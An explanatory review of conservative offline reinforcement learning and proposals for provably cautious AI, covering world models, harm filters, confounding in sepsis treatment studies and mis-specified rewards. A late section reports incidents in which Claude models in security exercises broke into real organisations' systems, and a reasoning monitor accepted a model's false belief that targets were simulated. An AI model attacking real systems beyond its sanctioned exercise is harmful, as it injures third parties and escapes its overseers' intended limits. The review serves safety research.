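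Developers of robot foundation models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, often use a stricter constraint: they fine-tune a model trained on images and text to imitate recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues tried this method in Minecraft with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4. Gemma's general knowledge clearly helped, since the fine-tuned model beat imitation from scratch, but pure imitation gives a policy no way to improve on its demonstrators' choices. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot recordings and tested its predictions, though not yet a robot's behaviour. People could steer the simulated robot to flip a bowl or move a towel, even though the recordings showed different actions in the same situation.

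### When more data stops helping

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether offline reinforcement learning improves steadily with data. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times more than usual. They made sure the data covered what the tasks required, and removed goals that might have needed behaviour outside the data. Even so, none of four standard methods, including IQL, solved all the tasks. All four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes, and much larger networks did not fix this.

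The number of steps in a task, rather than caution, seems to limit scaling. Park and colleagues tested this with a "combination lock" of up to 4,096 positions, where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. The data covered every position evenly, so they used a learning algorithm with no conservatism. Its value estimates were still less accurate for positions further from the goal, because each estimate builds on the estimate for the next position. The errors were much smaller when each update spanned 64 steps, which shortens the chain of estimates for 4,096 positions from 4,096 links to 64.

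The paper's own method, SHARSA, applies this idea and still keeps the agent close to the recorded data. A model trained on the recordings proposes several intermediate goals, the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value, and a second model imitates how recorded runs reached such goals. BCQ does something similar with single actions. In its two versions, SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

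Planning over recorded segments fits the idea of permitting only actions whose effects were observed, since each segment really happened. But SHARSA assumes that recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, and *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. For example, if two routes give the same reward for ten steps and differ only at the fiftieth, an objective that counts only the first ten steps scores them equally.

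Park and colleagues' results show that a billion records don't guarantee competence, even when the records contain everything the agent needs. Because the team designed the data to have good coverage, the results don't show how a conservative agent would perform when coverage is poor.

### Proposals to build caution into advanced AI

Some researchers want an advanced system to prove that an action is acceptable before taking it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs would affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

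This is a different kind of conservatism, because the system may do things that nobody has ever done, as long as the verifier can show that they meet the specification. The world model is the cautious part, and it should cover more possible effects than will really occur. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can list a range of things a person might do, and the plan must then be safe for all of them. For example, a car that allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment would drive very slowly to meet that standard.

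Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect, like Dreamer 4's, is level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 someone has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. They note that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

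One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a model can include its own uncertainty. In a simple example, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an n-step plan approved by the verifier is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% for the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.001%.

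They also argue that if an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably, then accurate enough world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to predict only how its own plan will unfold, while the verifier's model has to be right about every side effect the specification covers. A clumsy system can also do damage without predicting much.

The proof-writing part of the plan looks much more feasible than it did in 2024. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But stronger provers don't make a world model more accurate, and what is proved about an inaccurate model may not hold in the real world.

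*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that estimates harm cautiously. The filter keeps many theories of the world and updates the probability of each as data arrive. It blocks an action if any plausible theory puts the chance of harm above a limit. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories.

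Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and imply that some action has a 1%, 2%, 30% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is 5.4%, so a filter that limits the average to 10% allows the action. With α = 0.05, the first three theories are plausible and their highest estimate is 30%, so the cautious filter blocks the action. With α = 0.2, only the first two are plausible and their highest estimate is 2%, so the cautious filter allows it.

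Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories. The proof requires that the true theory be among those considered and that α be smaller than δ times that theory's initial probability. Meeting the second condition can require extreme caution, as with Cohen and Hutter's mentor-based agent. In the paper's test, an agent chose among ten options whose rewards it had to learn, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the filter blocked almost every action. Moderate values of α did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

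The set-up penalizes caution because the highest rewards were also the dangerous ones. But Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, since a simple theory may keep predicting harm from harmless actions no matter how much data there is. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in an imperfect neural network's risk estimate, which is model exploitation again. Computing the probabilities for realistic theories is also unsolved.

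The newest of these proposals, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), combines learning and checking. It proposes general-purpose world models that continually estimate their own reliability. In one example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never recorded the forklifts that use it. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified because the robot has rarely been there.

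When such an agent meets something new, a language model would write a small program describing how the new part of the world seems to work. The verifier would check the program, and the agent would plan with it, collect more experience and revise it. The check can find contradictions and violations of the specification, but it can't establish that a program written after a few observations describes the forklifts correctly. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that current methods for verifying an agent while it learns depend on strong assumptions that fail in open-ended settings.

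### New thoughts, familiar actions

A restriction on actions need not restrict thinking. A mathematician who finds a new proof still only writes on paper. An agent might likewise search through any ideas, as long as it carried them out by ordinary means. Arbital calls this *conservative planning*. An agent asked for a burrito may consider building one with microscopic machines, but it buys ingredients and cooks them because people usually make burritos that way. If an unusual step seems much better, the agent can ask a person before taking it.

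This keeps much of the benefit of a capable planner, but it also gives the rule more chances to fail. Suppose a planner considers a million plans, 10,000 of them harmful, and the rule wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a thousand. Ten harmful plans get through, and if one of them has the highest predicted value, the planner picks it. If the planner considers a billion plans at the same rates, 10,000 harmful plans get through. Arbital raises the same worry, that strong optimisation will find whatever loophole the definition of "conservative" contains.

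Whether an action counts as observed also depends on how the action is described. A computer-based agent acts only through key presses and mouse movements, which are all familiar, so the rule forbids nothing if it is applied to them individually. If it is applied to whole tasks, it forbids nearly everything, because almost every task is new. Designers therefore have to choose a level in between, such as "send an email" or "edit a file".

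That choice matters a great deal when an agent runs new code. "Run a program" is one of the most common actions in any record of computer use, but its effects depend almost entirely on which program it is. In the truck example, a planner could learn "drive" from a few trips because every drive changes the truck's location in the same way, but records of other programs are little help in predicting what a new one will do. An agent can't always find out by reading the code either, because no algorithm can determine what every possible program will do.

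Designers can treat the code as thought if it runs in a closed environment, with no access to the network or outside files, and returns only a result. They can then apply the restriction to what the agent does with the result. If the code needs outside access, they can check each file it changes and each message it sends, not just the command that starts it. Delgrange instead proposes having the language model write its programs in a formal language that existing tools can analyse.

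Some actions are hard to classify. A program that edits the agent's own memory or safety filter affects nothing outside the computer when it runs, but it may change everything the agent does afterwards. Sending a message to a person is a familiar action whatever the message says. But if the message contains instructions for an experiment nobody has tried, and the person follows them, the untested action takes place even though the agent only sent a message.

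## When familiar actions still do harm

Conservative methods permit only familiar actions, whose results are predictable but not necessarily harmless. An agent that keeps strictly to its data can still hurt people because of what the data contain or leave out, or because conditions have changed since the data were collected.

### Harm inside the record, and harm it leaves out

An agent that learns from records of harmful behaviour will treat that behaviour as normal, and even a perfect action model can't flag harm unless harm is among the facts it tracks. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models descriptions of a robot's actions and asked for plans. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal exactly as predicted but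 leaves it within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer achieves the same goal safely. On 1,044 hard tasks, the best planner failed to find a working plan for only 0.4%, but it gave a dangerous plan for about 28%.

To detect danger, the researchers added rules to the action descriptions. For example, placing a knife on a table raises a danger count if a child is near the table. They hid these rules from the language models, but a designer could give them to a planner and forbid any plan that raises the count. This explicit constraint works well with a strict action model, whose predictions are exact.

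Designers can also delete the harmful transitions from the training data. An ordinary learner might still try the deleted action, but a conservative agent is no longer permitted to take it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 16 simulated datasets. They removed every transition with a safety cost and trained two standard pessimistic algorithms on the rest. Overall, the agents did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, except on a task that involved moving in circles, where one robot's safety cost was 2.4 to 4.5, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 for the best specialised methods.

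Neither remedy works for harm that nobody measured. Doctors often give antibiotics to patients who show no sign of bacterial infection, which breeds resistant bacteria, as Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Much of that harm falls on later patients, so it doesn't appear in the records of those who took the drug.

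A familiar action can also cause harm that appears only after the log ends. Suppose the warehouse robot's log covers one week, and driving at 3 metres per second wears out the brakes in two months. Every transition in the log is accurate, but none shows a brake failure. Collecting a thousand more one-week logs from new robots wouldn't help. The designer needs a longer log or a sensor that measures brake wear.

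### A hidden reason for giving a drug

Suppose a hospital's records show that 95% of patients who received a certain drug recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The records don't show that a nurse gave the drug only to patients who seemed stable, about half of the total. An agent that relies on these records gives the drug to everyone. But unstable patients tolerate it badly, and only 25% of them recover on it.

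| Policy | Stable half | Unstable half | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Everyone gets the drug | 95% | 25% | 60% |

The agent predicts 95% but gets 60%, which is worse than before. The usual forms of caution don't prevent this. The drug is one of two common actions, so it is well within the support of the data, and the models in an ensemble would all predict 95%. The lower confidence bound is about 91% with 1,000 treated patients and 94.6% with 100,000, so more data only makes the agent more confident in the wrong number.

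Statisticians call this *confounding*, which occurs when a factor the analysis doesn't account for affects both the choice of action and the outcome. Giving the drug to an unstable patient looks familiar only because the records omit the nurse's judgement. If they included it, they would show that no unstable patient ever received the drug, and a conservative rule would forbid giving it to them.

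No statistical test can establish that a dataset includes every confounder, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Somebody who knows the hospital has to supply assumptions about what might be missing. The most cautious assumption is that the untreated patients could have responded to the drug in any way. The recovery rate if everyone took it could then be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range. The worst case is below the hospital's current rate of 72.5%, so a pessimistic agent would leave the decision to the nurse.

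*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) penalises uncertainty caused by hidden confounding. Its test simulated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated doctor knew which patients had diabetes, but the dataset left this out. The estimated uncertainty was highest for the one treatment that diabetes confounded. Penalising this uncertainty gave better results than ordinary offline reinforcement learning, especially when the hidden factor had a strong influence.

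A world model can also get the effect of a recorded factor wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on drives in the rain that predicts switching on the wipers will slow the car. The paper's algorithm tests which recorded quantities are still related when others are held fixed, and drops the other links from the model. This can separate the effect of the wipers from that of the brakes, but it can't find a factor missing from the record, such as a nurse's unwritten judgement.

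### What the sepsis studies found

Sepsis became the standard test for medical reinforcement learning because doctors make repeated decisions about it and intensive care units keep detailed records. The main decisions are how much fluid to give and how much of a *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure. The best-known system is the AI Clinician, published in 2018. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, say it showed that reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations from intensive-care data.

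The AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. It excluded any treatment that doctors had used fewer than five times in a state. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the system and found that this restriction was too weak. In one state, doctors usually gave very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 patients survived while 13 died. The learned policy chose large doses of both, which doctors had given only six times. All six patients survived, but that would happen by chance 60% of the time at the usual survival rate of 92%.

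There were other cases like this. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely made the policy's choice, they made it 1.5% of the time on average. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100.

A pessimistic agent would avoid this particular mistake and choose the usual treatment, because the lower confidence bound on survival is 0.81 for the 161 patients and 0.45 for the six.

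A second fault arose because the recordings stop after 20 steps at most, and the AI Clinician then adds a final transition to whether the patient was alive 90 days later. In the resulting model, critically ill patients can leave intensive care at any moment. In simulations of the learned policy, 53% of the patients who left and survived were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the real data. Pessimism doesn't help because the false transitions are common, so the designer has to mark the truncated recordings as unfinished.

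Confounding is harder to fix. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many still die, so the algorithm favoured an option that doctors rarely or never tried. Limiting the algorithm to common treatments rules out that option, but the gentler of two common treatments will still look better if doctors reserve the stronger one for sicker patients.

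Liu and colleagues found a similar bias against intervention, even though their system flagged treatments that were missing from the data. It rejected 69.9% of the doctors' actions as inferior, with 99% confidence. Yet it estimated that a policy of almost no treatment was about as good as the doctors' policy, which is a good reason to distrust that confidence. They reduced the bias by redefining the states so that patients whom doctors treated differently were less likely to share a state. This only works if the record contains whatever the doctors were reacting to.

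Even "commonly used in this state" is an unreliable standard. When Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly sorted patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed on only 26% of treatments.

Copying doctors closely can also be dangerous. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) trained a model to imitate doctors' doses. They then raised the lactate values in the patient data, which signal worsening shock, and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines recommend more support as lactate rises, but the model's average dose fell by about 15% before partly recovering at extreme values. Ren and Liao attribute the drop to unlabeled cases of comfort care, in which doctors withdraw treatment from dying patients. This explanation is plausible but untested, and changing lactate alone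 may also create patients unlike any in the data. The two standard measures did not reveal the problem, since the imitator scored better on both than a second model whose doses rose with lactate.

More recent work casts doubt on reported improvements over doctors. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. In an initial comparison, CQL, BCQ and IQL showed no improvement over the doctors. With a different reward, CQL appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, on a scale where 1 is roughly the distance from full health to death. The result was highly significant and passed a standard check for hidden confounders. But the gain fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after Rhee subtracted the disability predicted by each patient's condition on arrival.

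In a perfect evaluation, this subtraction would lower both policies' scores equally and leave the gap unchanged. The evaluation's scores therefore probably reflected how ill the patients were as well as how well the treatment worked. Part of the fall may have occurred because the corrected reward also left out an extra penalty for death.

Modest confounding can explain an impressive result. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, the 2025 OVISS study projected that following a model's timing for one vasopressor would lower the odds of death by 19%. By the usual formula, a hidden factor could explain the whole reduction if it made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive the drug at a time other than the model's and 1.46 times as likely to die.

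A randomized trial removes the confounding because chance determines who gets which treatment. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that actions should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible they are.

### When the same action has different effects

An action's effects can also change after they are recorded. The dispatcher in the earlier example sent 1% of trucks through a tunnel, and those trips were worth twice as much as trips by the main road. If a new policy sends every truck that way, the tunnel jams. Each driver takes a familiar action in a familiar place, and only the number of other trucks is new. A competitor could cause the same jam if its software learned from similar records.

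One safeguard is to compare predicted results with real ones and suspend the policy when the gap grows. In the tunnel example, the policy would still do harm for one morning before being suspended. If an action is irreversible, the agent must check whether its surroundings still match those in the data before it acts.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which such a mismatch caused harm. Anthropic's Claude models were taking part in security exercises with fictional targets, and their instructions said they had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The same kind of action would have been harmless in an isolated exercise.

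Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. The September assessment revised that view. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the systems as real when they saw the same evidence without the earlier steps. When Anthropic restarted the model partway through with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

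These models weren't limited to recorded actions, so the incidents don't test conservative methods directly. But a familiarity check could have failed in the same way, since such exercises normally involve attacking a target.

The safeguard therefore has to check the context without relying on the agent's account of it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in tests. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. Newer models behave better but still need such barriers. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about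 30% of the time.

### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

A designer can also give an agent the wrong goal, and pessimism sometimes makes the mistake harder to notice. Li and colleagues took standard robot datasets and replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows the average number of steps the robots then stayed upright, out of a maximum of 1,000. ATAC is a pessimistic algorithm that, like RAMBO, trains against an adversary.

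| Algorithm and data | Recorded runs | True reward | Zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopping robot, random actions | 22 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| ATAC, hopping robot, half-trained policy | 457 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| CQL, walking robot, half-trained policy | 840 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

ATAC kept the hopping robot upright far longer than it stayed up in the recordings, even with rewards that favoured falling. CQL did badly with every reward in this test, including the true one.

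Li and colleagues call the effect a *survival instinct*. A recording stops when the robot falls, and for these tests they also deleted the falls. The data therefore contain nothing after a fall, and a pessimistic agent assumes the worst about what follows. Suppose the reversed reward is −1 for each step upright, the lowest possible reward is −2, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Hopping forever is worth −100. Falling after 50 steps is worth about −160, with −39.5 from the steps and −121 from what follows, so the agent keeps hopping. An agent that treats a fall as the end, with no further penalties, values falling after 50 steps at −39.5 and chooses to fall.

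The effect depends on what Li and colleagues call a *positive bias* in the data, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. The hopping data meet this condition fairly well because bad runs end early. For a running robot whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, training on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. It also did worse than training on the true reward on more varied hopping and walking data, which offer more ways to survive without doing the task. Broad coverage usually helps offline learning, but it can therefore make a wrong reward more harmful.

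Even the right reward may not help if the bias conflicts with the designer's intentions. Suppose an intensive-care recording stops when a patient goes home. The designer gives a reward of 1 for discharge but forgets to mark it as a successful final state. If rewards can be as low as −1 and γ is 0.99, a pessimistic agent values discharge at 1 − 99 = −98 and keeping the patient in bed at 0, so it never sends anyone home. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their robot-arm tasks by marking each success as a final state.

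They also warn that a conservative agent can preserve social biases in its data, and that changing the rewards won't easily remove those biases. If a bank has never lent to people from a certain neighbourhood, no reward for fair lending will get the agent to make loans there, because such loans are outside the data.

Li and colleagues suggest training an agent with wrong rewards as a routine test. If the agent behaves much the same when every reward is set to zero, the data largely determine its behaviour. To change that behaviour, the designer has to add, remove or relabel records.
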